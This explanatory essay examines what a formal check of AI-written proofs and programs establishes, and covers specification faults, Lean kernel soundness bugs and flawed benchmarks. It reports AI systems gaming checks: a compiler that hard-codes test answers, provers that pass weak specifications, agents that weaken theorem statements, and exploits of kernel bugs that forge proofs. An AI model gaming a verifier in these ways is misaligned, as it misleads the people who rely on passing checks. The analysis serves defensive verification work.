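# Trust in specifications when AI outputs are formally checked

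## What a specification is and what a formal check proves

Formal verification uses a computer and the rules of logic to establish that a program or a mathematical argument meets a precisely stated requirement. For decades it was slow work for specialists. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. AI has made the work faster. Hales also reports that an Anthropic project generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026. Nobody is going to read that proof, which is 13 million lines long. People who accept a proof like that do so because a program checked it, so it matters exactly what such a check establishes.

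Every formal check involves four parts. The *intent* is what the person asking for the output wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. The *specification* states precisely, in a form a machine can check, what an output must satisfy. The *output* is what the AI delivers, such as a program or a proof. The *checker* is a program that takes the specification and the output and reports either that the output satisfies the specification or that it could not confirm this. Because the checker does not take the intent as input, it cannot determine whether the specification is the right one, as Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *claimcheck*, a study of mismatches between English requirements and formal ones.

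### Theorems, contracts and tests

In mathematics, the specification is a theorem statement and the output is a proof. Lean, a proof assistant and programming language widely used to check AI-written proofs, treats the two separately. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement even though it is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no valid proof of the statement exists. Mathematicians tend to call both the statement and the proof "a theorem", which hides the difference.

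For programs, the usual specification is a *contract*. Its preconditions state what must be true of the inputs, and its postconditions state what must then be true of the result. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has an example program that takes two integers x and y and returns x + y and x − y. The postcondition requires the first result to be greater than x and the second to be less than x. Dafny correctly rejects the program, since y might be zero or negative. With the precondition 0 < y added, the same program passes. According to the guide, Dafny may also reject a correct program because it failed to find the proof.

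A test suite is also a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that repeats. A test that expects [1, 3, 4] settles which result is correct for that input. The expected answer here is the *test oracle*, meaning whatever determines whether a result on a test input counts as correct.

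| | Theorem | Contract | Test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Formal statement | Preconditions and postconditions | Inputs with expected results |
| Output | Proof | Program | Program |
| Checker | Proof assistant | Program verifier | Test runner |
| What acceptance means | The statement follows from the axioms | Every allowed input gives a result that meets the postconditions | The listed inputs gave the expected results |

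### What the kernel does

Hales defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check takes so many steps that software does it.

Most of Lean exists to help people and AI systems find proofs. It has *tactics*, which are programs that construct pieces of a proof, and Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. Only the *kernel*, a small core program, decides whether a proof is valid. In Lean a statement is a *type*, roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the object it receives and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

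*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, calls the principle behind this design the de Bruijn criterion. A reader who trusts the kernel can ignore how the proof was found, however complicated the search. A buggy tactic or an AI guessing at random may waste a lot of computing time, but it still has to produce a complete proof, which the kernel checks by the same rules. Dafny relies instead on an automatic solver called Z3, so its users have to trust a larger body of code.

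The kernel is also software, and it has had bugs. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes that AI agents are good at finding them, and his team published two postmortems on kernel bugs in August 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels, so that users can check the same proof with several kernels. One of the four has a machine-checked proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, the kernel's algorithm cannot accept a contradiction. This is a serious answer to the worry that the checker is wrong, but it doesn't show that the statement was the right one. The Lean reference manual separates the two questions and says that Lean can settle only whether the statement has a proof.

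### Why a proof covers every input

A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, a program for absolute value returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. Testing it on −7 and getting 7 shows only that it works for −7. A verifier instead treats x as any integer and checks each path through the code. On one path x is below zero, so −x is above zero. On the other, x is at least zero and the program returns it unchanged. These are the only paths, so the result is at least zero for every integer. Loops need an *invariant*, a property that holds when the loop starts and that each pass preserves, so it holds after any number of passes.

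Lahiri places runtime checks between tests and proofs. With a runtime check, the program evaluates its own postcondition each time it runs. This catches a violation when it occurs but offers no assurance beforehand.

The difference matters more when the programmer is an AI under pressure to pass a check. In an earlier essay, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura describes a C compiler, written by a team of AI agents, that hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. A table of memorized answers can pass any fixed list of tests, but it cannot cover infinitely many inputs. De Moura concludes that nobody can game a proof. He is right that memorizing answers won't work, but an AI could still exploit a flaw in the specification.

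In the essay's main example, an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed piece of data returns the original. The theorem covers every input smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) at every compression level, which is far more than any test suite could check. The size limit is a precondition that the AI chose because it was enough to finish the proof, and the theorem doesn't apply to data at or above that size. The theorem also doesn't require the compressed data to be shorter than the original, so a pair of functions that copied their input unchanged would satisfy it.

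### Sorting a list

Suppose someone asks an AI to sort a list of numbers, and the AI delivers this in Dafny:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the postcondition. It requires the result r to be in increasing order, with ties allowed, so for any two positions i and j with i before j, the number at i must be no larger than the number at j. The program below it ignores the input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the postcondition holds for every input and the program passes.

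Amster and colleagues use the same example, and it is an old one. A lecture slide, the University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*, has a program that overwrites an array of n items with the numbers 1 to n. That passes too. The repair is to require that the result contain the same items as the input:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

A *multiset* is a collection in which order does not matter but repeats count. If the specification compared ordinary sets instead, a program that dropped the second 3 from [3, 1, 3] would pass, because the sets for [3, 1, 3] and [1, 3] are equal. With both clauses, the only acceptable result for the input [3, 1, 3] is [1, 3, 3], and the program that returns the empty list fails.

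A gap like the missing clause is sometimes discovered when other code depends on it. When Dafny checks a program that calls a method, it uses the method's contract and ignores the body. The guide shows this with an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. Dafny cannot prove in the calling program that the absolute value of 3 is 3, because a method that always returned 0 would meet the same contract. The failed proof prompts someone to look for the cause. If no other verified code needs the missing property, no such failure occurs to reveal the gap.

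A contract can also be too strict. If the first clause used `<` instead of `<=` and the second stayed the same, the result would have to be strictly increasing. No list could then satisfy both clauses for the input [3, 1, 3], because the correct answer has two equal neighbours and every other list has either the wrong items or the wrong order. Dafny would reject every sorting program, including the correct ones. An AI could get a passing verdict by adding a precondition that the input has no repeats. A correct program would then verify, but the contract would guarantee nothing for [3, 1, 3].

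Preconditions can also empty a contract completely. Put these two lines above the postconditions:

```
  requires |s| > 5
  requires |s| < 5
```

If a program's preconditions require a list to be both longer and shorter than five items, no input can meet them. Dafny only has to show that the program behaves correctly on inputs that meet the preconditions, so any program passes. The documentation of Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, a feature of a commercial verification tool, gives a similar example in which a number must be greater than 2 and less than 1. In a long contract, the conflicting assumptions may be far apart, which makes the contradiction much harder to spot. *VerusEval* (2026), a paper on AI-written contracts for Rust programs, describes a second case in which any program passes, where the postcondition is always true.

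### Faithful, too weak, too strong, vacuous

To define these faults exactly, let W be the set of input–output pairs that the person wanted, and let A be the set that the specification accepts. W includes every pair whose input nobody cares about. A contract accepts a pair if the input breaks a precondition or the output meets the postconditions.

- A specification is *faithful* if A = W.
- It is *too weak* if A contains some pair outside W, so that an unwanted output can pass.
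- It is *too strong* if W contains some pair outside A, so that the specification rules out an output that would have been fine.
- It is *vacuous* if A contains every pair, so that the check places no limit on the output.

Here are the versions of the sorting contract, with three possible results for the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Contract | [1, 3, 3] | [ ] | [9] | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing order | accepts | accepts | accepts | too weak |
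| Increasing order, same items | accepts | rejects | rejects | none (faithful) |
| Strictly increasing order, same items | rejects | rejects | rejects | too strong |
| Strictly increasing order | rejects | accepts | accepts | both too weak and too strong |
| Contradictory preconditions | accepts | accepts | accepts | vacuous |

Whether a contract is faithful depends on the intent as well as the text. Suppose the items are customer records and the program sorts them by surname. The contract with both clauses accepts two customers called Jones in either order. If the person wanted a *stable* sort, which leaves equal entries in their original order, that contract is too weak. If they did not care, it is faithful, and a contract that required stability would be too strong. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, note that no program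 can check directly whether A equals W, because only the user knows W. Existing methods for detecting unfaithful specifications all use some stand-in for W.

AI systems make these mistakes in practice. One programming problem in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for AI-written specifications, required the numbers in each pair to have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that only ruled out pairs of two even numbers, so it accepted (3, 6). *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an AI-written contract with two faults, for a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The postcondition covered only lowercase letters, and accepted any capital as the answer. The precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. *Spec-Harness* calls that precondition too strong, but it weakens the contract as a whole, because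 any result is acceptable for an excluded input.

A passing formal check does not show whether the specification is too weak, too strong or correct. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 produced a postcondition of each kind over several attempts at one task, and the program verified against all three. A program fails against a too-strong specification only when its results fall outside that specification, so even this fault can go unnoticed.

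Researchers often describe these faults with the words "sound" and "complete", but they use them in opposite senses. Lahiri treats a specification as a claim about correct programs, which is sound if it does not reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. Dai and colleagues treat it as a description of a set of behaviours, which is sound if everything it accepts is intended and complete if it accepts everything intended. The contract that requires only increasing order is therefore sound but incomplete in Lahiri's usage, and complete but unsound in theirs. *VerusEval* and *Verus-SpecGym* follow the second usage for postconditions, while *Spec-Harness* uses "completeness" as Lahiri does. From here on, "too weak" and "too strong" replace both words for specifications. "Sound" keeps its usual sense for a logic or a kernel, which is sound if it never accepts a proof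 of something false.

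## The argument that checking moves trust to the specification

Someone who hires a programmer and never reads the code is relying on the programmer. A formal check lets them rely on other things instead, and people often say that this moves trust from whoever made the output to the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe the same shift as a moved bottleneck in *The proof is in the spec*, a post from the verification company Runtime Verification. They say AI has made proofs easy to produce, so the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions.

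### The premises

Let S be the specification. Let R be the requirement, meaning what the person wanted to be true once the output is in use. Let K be the facts about the world that connect the two. The argument then runs:

1. If the checker accepts an output, the output satisfies S.
2. S and K together imply R.
3. K is true.
4. The checker accepted this output.

Therefore R holds. None of these premises depends on who made the output, so the argument applies equally to output from a careful expert and from an AI that cheats whenever it can. Some proposals for safe AI rely on this feature.

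K is almost irrelevant in pure mathematics, because a theorem is not about sensors or customers. It matters for software that controls something. In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two researchers at AT&T, worked out how the specifications of such software depend on facts about the world.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. The software receives a signal when someone inserts a coin and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. "Entries never exceed payments" is a requirement but not yet a specification, because the software can't detect a visitor entering.

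Two facts about the turnstile fill the gap. Each entry needs its own push beforehand, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Suppose the specification requires the software to keep the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes has reached the number of coins. If the lock engages quickly enough, pushes never exceed coins. Entries never exceed pushes, so entries never exceed coins, as the zoo wanted. But if a visitor climbs over the barrier, the premise that each entry needs a push is false, and the visitor gets in free even though the software still meets its specification.

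Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes this relationship as E, S ⊢ R, where E stands for the environment and corresponds to K. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S alone. Anyone who claims this must write down every fact the deduction uses, so others can question those facts.

Some facts deserve more questioning than others. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* distinguishes laws of nature from hypotheses that might stop holding (nobody uses a handbrake below −50°) and from expectations about people (a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator). Its running example is an electronic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, because this usually means the driver wants to leave, but the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts.

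K may also include the claim that a formal model behaves like the real program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a widely used distributed database. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the paper on Raft, the algorithm that Etcd implements. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI systems, such models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code. A proof about a model that doesn't match the code can be valid and still not apply to the real program.

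### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind and ran off the end of the runway. Two people died.

An aircraft needs its ground braking systems to work as soon as it lands and to stay off in the air. The A320's control system could not directly detect whether the aircraft was on the ground, so its designers relied on indirect signs. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required both shock absorbers to be compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate wheel-speed condition. Their assumption, K, was that an aircraft on the runway would quickly meet these conditions.

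At Warsaw, the right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The aircraft was flying about 20 knots faster than the recommended speed for its weight, so the wings were still carrying much of the load. According to an engineering analysis published by the University of Bielefeld, the lightly loaded tyres slid on the water and never reached the required rotation speed. The pilot was already trying to brake, but the spoilers and reversers started only when the left gear touched down, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

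The control system did what its specification required. A proof that it would do so for every possible input would have been correct, but the aircraft would still have run off the runway. Turning wheels are a good sign that an aircraft is on the ground when the runway is dry, but not when it is flooded. The weather and the high speed also contributed to the accident, partly by making K false.

### A bound on the risk

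People are never certain of these premises, but they can add up the ways in which they might fail. Consider three possibilities:

- F: the checker can be fooled, meaning that it would accept some output that violates S.
- U: S is unfaithful in the dangerous direction, meaning that some output could satisfy S and still fail to bring about R, even with K true.
- N: K is not true.

Suppose an output passes the check but R fails. If F were false, the output would satisfy S. If U were also false, S and K together would guarantee R. If N were false as well, K would be true and R would hold. But R failed, so at least one of F, U and N must be the case. The probability that at least one of several things is true is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which gives:

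Pr(the output passes and is wrong) ≤ Pr(F) + Pr(U) + Pr(N)

A specification that is merely too strong adds nothing to this sum, because it doesn't let bad outputs through.

Here is the bound with some invented numbers:

| | Checker can be fooled | S too weak | K false | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Checker ten times safer | 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.51% |
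| Review halves the risk in S | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

With these numbers, an enormous improvement to the checker helps much less than a moderate improvement to the specification. This is the quantitative argument that trust moves to the specification, and it depends on the specification being the weakest part.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the producer, because F, U and N describe what could happen with any output. This holds only if the producer can't make K false and had no influence on S. A program could make K false by overwriting memory that must stay untouched for K to hold. If an AI drafts the specification as well as the program, the probability of U depends on that AI.

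For the same reason, the bound covers any number of outputs at once. If people check a thousand programs against one specification, with the same K, the chance that any of them passes and is wrong is still at most 2.6%. A thousand different specifications, each with a 2% chance of being too weak, would include 20 weak ones on average. It is therefore worth reviewing one specification carefully and using it many times.

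The bound limits the chance that an output both passes and is wrong, which is easy to confuse with the chance that a passing output is wrong. Dividing the bound by the chance of passing gives a limit on the latter chance. That limit is 5.2% for a producer whose outputs pass half the time and 26% for one whose outputs pass one time in ten. A passing proof of a famous open problem therefore calls for more suspicion than a passing answer to a homework exercise, even though the same checker accepted both.

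### Why searching makes a weak specification worse

Suppose a specification really is slightly too weak. How much harm this does depends on the producer and the task.

Suppose 60% of a producer's attempts are right, and another 0.1% are wrong but pass because of the gap in the specification. The checker rejects the rest, and the producer tries again until something passes. The share of passing outputs that are wrong is 0.001 / (0.6 + 0.001), or about 0.17%, which most people could accept.

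If the same producer faces a much harder task, where only one attempt in 100,000 is right but 0.1% still fall into the gap, the share of passing outputs that are wrong becomes 0.001 / (0.00001 + 0.001), or about 99%. The producer keeps trying until something passes, and wrong answers that pass are now a hundred times more common than right ones. This happens even though the producer is no less honest than before. If the task is impossible, every output that passes is wrong.

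A producer that looks for gaps makes this worse by raising the 0.1%. A human programmer asked to sort a list would almost never return the empty list, so the contract that requires only increasing order could stay flawed for years without causing harm. An AI trained to get programs past the verifier could find the flaw quickly, because a program that always returns the empty list is about the simplest one that passes. Tolmach and Klaus similarly argue that an agent rewarded for getting a proof accepted has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

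The bound has to cover this kind of producer. With a 2% chance that S has such a gap, the ordinary producer on the easier task gets a wrong output accepted about once in 30,000 cases. A producer that always finds the gap does so in 2% of cases, the most the bound permits. A specification's good record with human programmers is therefore weak evidence that it will hold up against an AI making thousands of attempts.

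### The checker still needs trust

The claim that trust moves only to the specification is false if taken literally, because K and the checker must also be trusted. Warsaw shows this for K. In the summer of 2026, people learned how much work it takes to keep a checker trustworthy when AI systems are searching for its flaws.

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof in Lean. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, a separately written kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the episode, points out that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

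The disproof was invalid. Leonardo de Moura explains how it passed the checks in a postmortem that skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When one data type appears nested inside the definition of another, Lean's kernel builds a simplified auxiliary type and checks that. The simplified type omitted a parameter that the nested type never used, so the kernel never checked the parameter's contents. A malformed expression hidden there made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Nanoda did check the parameter, but an unrelated bug made it accept the hidden expression. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week earlier, and the disproof passed only the older version.

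Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem on 28 July, and the Lean team had a fix an hour after the report. In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) then used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean listed the proof as relying on no axioms. Brossard took the episode as evidence that rechecking a proof with an independent kernel had not been enough. De Moura is more hopeful in a postmortem, concluding that independent kernels still work as long as users keep both kernels up to date, because the forgery needed a bug in each.

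De Moura is right that a second kernel helps, but it helps less when the kernels share flaws. If each of two kernels had a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that both had one would be 0.01% only if the flaws were independent. A third kernel, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. Lean's August release notes (2026) described a different bug, and Nanoda had also accepted the bogus proof that exploited it.

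Lean's notes for 22 July, three days before the Collatz repository appeared, report another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes for 10 August list further soundness fixes. Also in August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported a bug found with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits for it. One flaw was a memory error rather than a logical one. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory, and an attacker could have used that to produce a false proof.

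An ordinary proof would have been very unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug. Triggering it required a program that sent a malformed definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches such errors. Like a flaw in a specification, a flaw in a checker may do no harm until something starts looking for it.

People can also unknowingly add to the code that the check relies on. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows a very short Lean file that appears to prove the theorem. The file uses a function that extracts part of a text. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returns nothing, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results gives a contradiction.

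Trail of Bits stress that this was not a kernel bug. The file used the `native_decide` option, which lets a proof rely on the results of compiled code, so anyone who accepts the proof is trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. Users can detect this by having Lean list the axioms a proof depends on, because the option adds one to the list, but that check would not have exposed the Collatz forgery.

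Still, there is good reason to worry more about specifications than about kernels. Everyone who uses Lean shares the same few kernels, so a single repair protects every user. Lean's developers also run a public site where anyone can submit a new kernel and disagreements between kernels expose bugs. Specifications get much less shared attention. Each new one can be wrong in its own way, and sometimes only one person has any reason to read it.

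### When the move is a gain

Moving trust to the specification helps if people can judge the specification better than the output. Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the ideal case. Its statement takes one line, has not changed in more than 350 years, and can be understood by a mathematics student, while the formal proof is 13 million lines long. Some other theorems are further from this ideal because stating them formally takes thousands of lines of definitions.

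Unlike Fermat's theorem, a lot of software takes a long document to specify. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made this point in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which became the best-known attack on program verification. They argued that a standard algorithm has a short specification that may stay the same for centuries, while the specification of a working system is often about as large as the system itself and changes daily or even hourly. Their extreme example is the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. Someone who formalized those rules would have to check a very long document against the railway's pay agreements, and again after every change, which might be no easier than checking the program.

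Length is only a rough guide, though, because a short formula can be harder to judge than a page of ordinary code, particularly for someone who doesn't read formal notation. The correct sorting contract differs by one word from a contract that lets a program drop repeated items, and a reader could easily miss the difference. Sometimes people can judge the output directly. De Millo and colleagues mention SYNCHEM, a program that worked out how to make organic chemicals. People could test a recipe by seeing whether it produced the chemical, and De Millo and colleagues couldn't see how anyone would begin to write a formal specification that improved on that test.

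Large specifications can still be worth the effort when the system is important and stable. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires for every input. Experts first spent years on the specification. Few companies would spend years specifying a billing system whose rules will change next month.

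### The dispute over program verification

The main argument of De Millo and colleagues was about belief more than specifications. They wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, explain it to colleagues, generalize it and use it elsewhere. They argued that nobody would do this with a program verification, which is long, shallow and boring, so verification could not give people confidence in programs. They also predicted that no automatic verifier would ever approve a real, complex program.

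The prediction was wrong, as seL4 shows. The argument about belief has held up better, but it now applies to the kernel and the theorem statement instead of the proof. Readers can leave the proof to the kernel, but many people do read the kernel and the statement. This social process was still useful for checking the checker in the Collatz case, where two kernels accepted a false result and a person found the problem within three days of publication.

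Some mathematicians still find this unsatisfying. Benjamin Friedman's essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) responds to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean proofs. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, and argues that mathematicians should keep studying results until they have convinced themselves. He has a good point about understanding, since a certificate doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Understanding matters less for software. Someone who compresses a file wants the same file back, and rarely needs to know why the method works.

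De Millo and colleagues also objected that what people want from a program is informal while the program is formal, so someone has to take an informal step from one to the other, and no proof covers that step. They also held that a proof has value only if people write the program and the specification independently, whereas in practice developers change one to fit the other when the two disagree. That claim goes too far, because a proof is valid however the program and specification were written. But if someone keeps adjusting a specification until the program passes, it may end up describing what the program does rather than what anyone wanted. The AI's choice of a size limit for the zlib theorem is a mild case of this.

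Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later wrote that it contained excellent observations but wrong conclusions. In his view, it compared sensible engineering that ignored verification with a kind of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts believed in, though he conceded that there were quite a few of them.

Two later critics focused on the world outside the proof. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) recalls how, in October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. Smith argued that a proof can show that a program is correct relative to a model, but not that the model fits the world. James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) argued that proofs apply to algorithms, which are abstract, while a running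 program is a physical process, so only observation can show how a machine will behave. Defenders of verification answered that they had never claimed to prove anything about physical hardware.

No proof can establish all of K, as Smith and Fetzer argue, or that S matches what people want, as De Millo and colleagues argue. In terms of the bound, this means the probabilities of N and U are never zero, but none of these arguments shows that they are large. Fetzer's argument applies equally to unverified programs, because they run on the same hardware, so it gives no reason to prefer them.

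De Millo and colleagues warned of a practical risk that the bound leaves out. People who believe a system cannot fail tend to remove the safeguards they built when they were less sure. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they reasoned that verified programs shouldn't have any. If the specification is wrong, nothing is left to limit the damage. A verified program can therefore be less likely to fail than an ordinary one but do more harm when it does.

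### Does the specification need its own specification?

If an output needs a specification because people can't be trusted to get it right, the specification seems to need one too, for the same reason. Someone could write a second specification to check the first against, but that one could also be wrong, and so on without end.

In practice the sequence stops when someone compares a formal text with what they want and judges that it fits. Jackson says that every basic term in a formal description needs a *designation*, an ordinary-language rule for recognizing what the term refers to. For a predicate Mother(x, y), "x is the mother of y" is a poor rule because it leaves open whether adoptive mothers count. "x is the genetic mother of y" is better, though Jackson notes that genetic engineering might one day make even that unclear. No rule covers every case, and conclusions drawn about the world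 from a formal description can't be more accurate than its designations.

The regress therefore rules out a proof that the specification is right, but an extra level can still be useful. For example, people can check a sorting contract against a simple case by asking whether it gives [1, 3, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3], and almost anyone can judge the answer. An extra level is worthwhile if people can judge it more reliably than the level above and if it doesn't repeat the same mistake. A second specification as long and obscure as the first wouldn't help.

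People can also get the final, informal step badly wrong. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light showed only whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson traces the mistake partly to the lack of a clear designation for "valve shut". A formal proof that the light matched the current would not have helped the operators, who needed to know the position of the valve.

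## Theorem statements that say something other than the theorem

Formal statements often differ from the theorems they are named after, sometimes by a single symbol. This happens even though theorems should be among the easiest things to specify, since mathematicians define their terms more exactly than control panel designers do.

A formal statement is too weak if it claims less than the theorem does, and too strong if it claims more. Leaving out part of the conclusion makes the statement weaker, and so does adding an extra hypothesis (something the theorem assumes). Leaving out a hypothesis makes the statement stronger, because it then has to hold in more cases, and this often makes it false.

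The version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Xena is false because it lacks a hypothesis that excludes zero. Requiring both a and b to be positive fixes the statement. No condition on c is needed, since aⁿ + bⁿ is then positive and c cannot be 0. Requiring only a to be positive is not enough, because 1³ + 0³ = 1³.

Anyone trying to prove the false version would fail and probably find out why. An AI asked to settle it either way could disprove it, and someone might then carelessly announce a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. A statement that is too weak is harder to notice, because Lean accepts the proof and nobody has a reason to look further.

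### Lean's conventions

A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type. Ordinary mathematics leaves 1/0 undefined, but in Mathlib it equals 0, and so does the square root of any negative real number. For natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division rounds down, so 1/2 = 0. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, and experts know to add a condition such as "x is not zero" where it matters. But a statement copied symbol by symbol from a textbook can mean something different in Lean.

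Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built an example from the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For even n ≥ 6, the usual claim is that there are odd primes p and q with p + q = n. Karazoupis instead wrote (p + q) − n = 0. The two equations are equivalent in school algebra, but in Lean's natural numbers, subtraction gives 0 when the result would otherwise be negative. The second equation therefore holds whenever p + q is at most n, so p = q = 3 satisfies it for every even n ≥ 6. With n = 20, for instance, 6 − 20 = 0.

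All six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran correctly accepted the proof, because it is a valid proof of a trivial fact. Karazoupis then redid the sums in ordinary integers for 999,998 even numbers, and 3 and 3 gave the correct total only for n = 6. Reversing the subtraction would not help, because n − (p + q) = 0 holds whenever p + q is at least n, and such primes always exist because there is no largest prime. The safe version is p + q = n, which uses no subtraction.

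Library definitions can hide a condition that the original theorem lacks. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of AI translations of theorem statements into Lean, describes a translation that used Mathlib's `HasSum` to express that a series of real numbers converges. `HasSum` requires the terms to give the same total in any order. This excludes the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to the natural logarithm of 2 in its usual order but can give other totals when reordered. The original theorem had no such restriction. Two AI judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted the translation, and only a later check in Lean exposed the extra assumption.

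*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if an AI writes all their proofs, because learning to read it takes much less time than learning to write it. The advice is sensible, but the `HasSum` case suggests that readers also need to look up what each library term means.

### Faults in five benchmarks

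Researchers measure AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of formal problem statements without proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, ICML 2026) audited five widely used benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. These exist in many corrected and converted copies, so the audit covered 13 variants with about 10,000 problems in total.

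| Fault | Intended problem | Lean version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped hypothesis | 997 different points have at least 1,991 midpoints | The points may coincide | False |
| Missing part | Prove an inequality about triangles and find when equality holds | Only the inequality | Too weak |
| Wrong number type | Show that one set of whole numbers lies inside another | Subtraction stops at zero | False |
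| Contradictory assumptions | A repeating word has shortest period N | No number below N is a period, including 0 | Vacuous |
| Error in the source | Solve x² + y² − 1 = 4xy in integers | A published solution with two variables swapped | False |

The set problem comes from FormalMath. The set M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, and N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, the set N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, while M is {2, 5, 10, …}, so M lies inside N. In Lean's natural numbers, b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so all three give 5. N then no longer contains 1 or 2, so it lies inside M, the reverse of the correct answer.

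The word problem is vacuous because every word matches itself after a shift of zero places, so 0 always counts as a period. Another FormalMath problem has a similar flaw. It concerns a sequence whose terms a_d, summed over all divisors d of n, equal 2ⁿ for every positive n. The Lean version also applies this rule to n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ = 1. No sequence satisfies the rule, so a prover can derive any conclusion from it.

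Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for risky patterns. For example, when a program finds a subtraction of natural numbers, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that the result can't go below zero, and reports a problem only if it can't. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, and some are false alarms, but 398 come with a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample to the statement.

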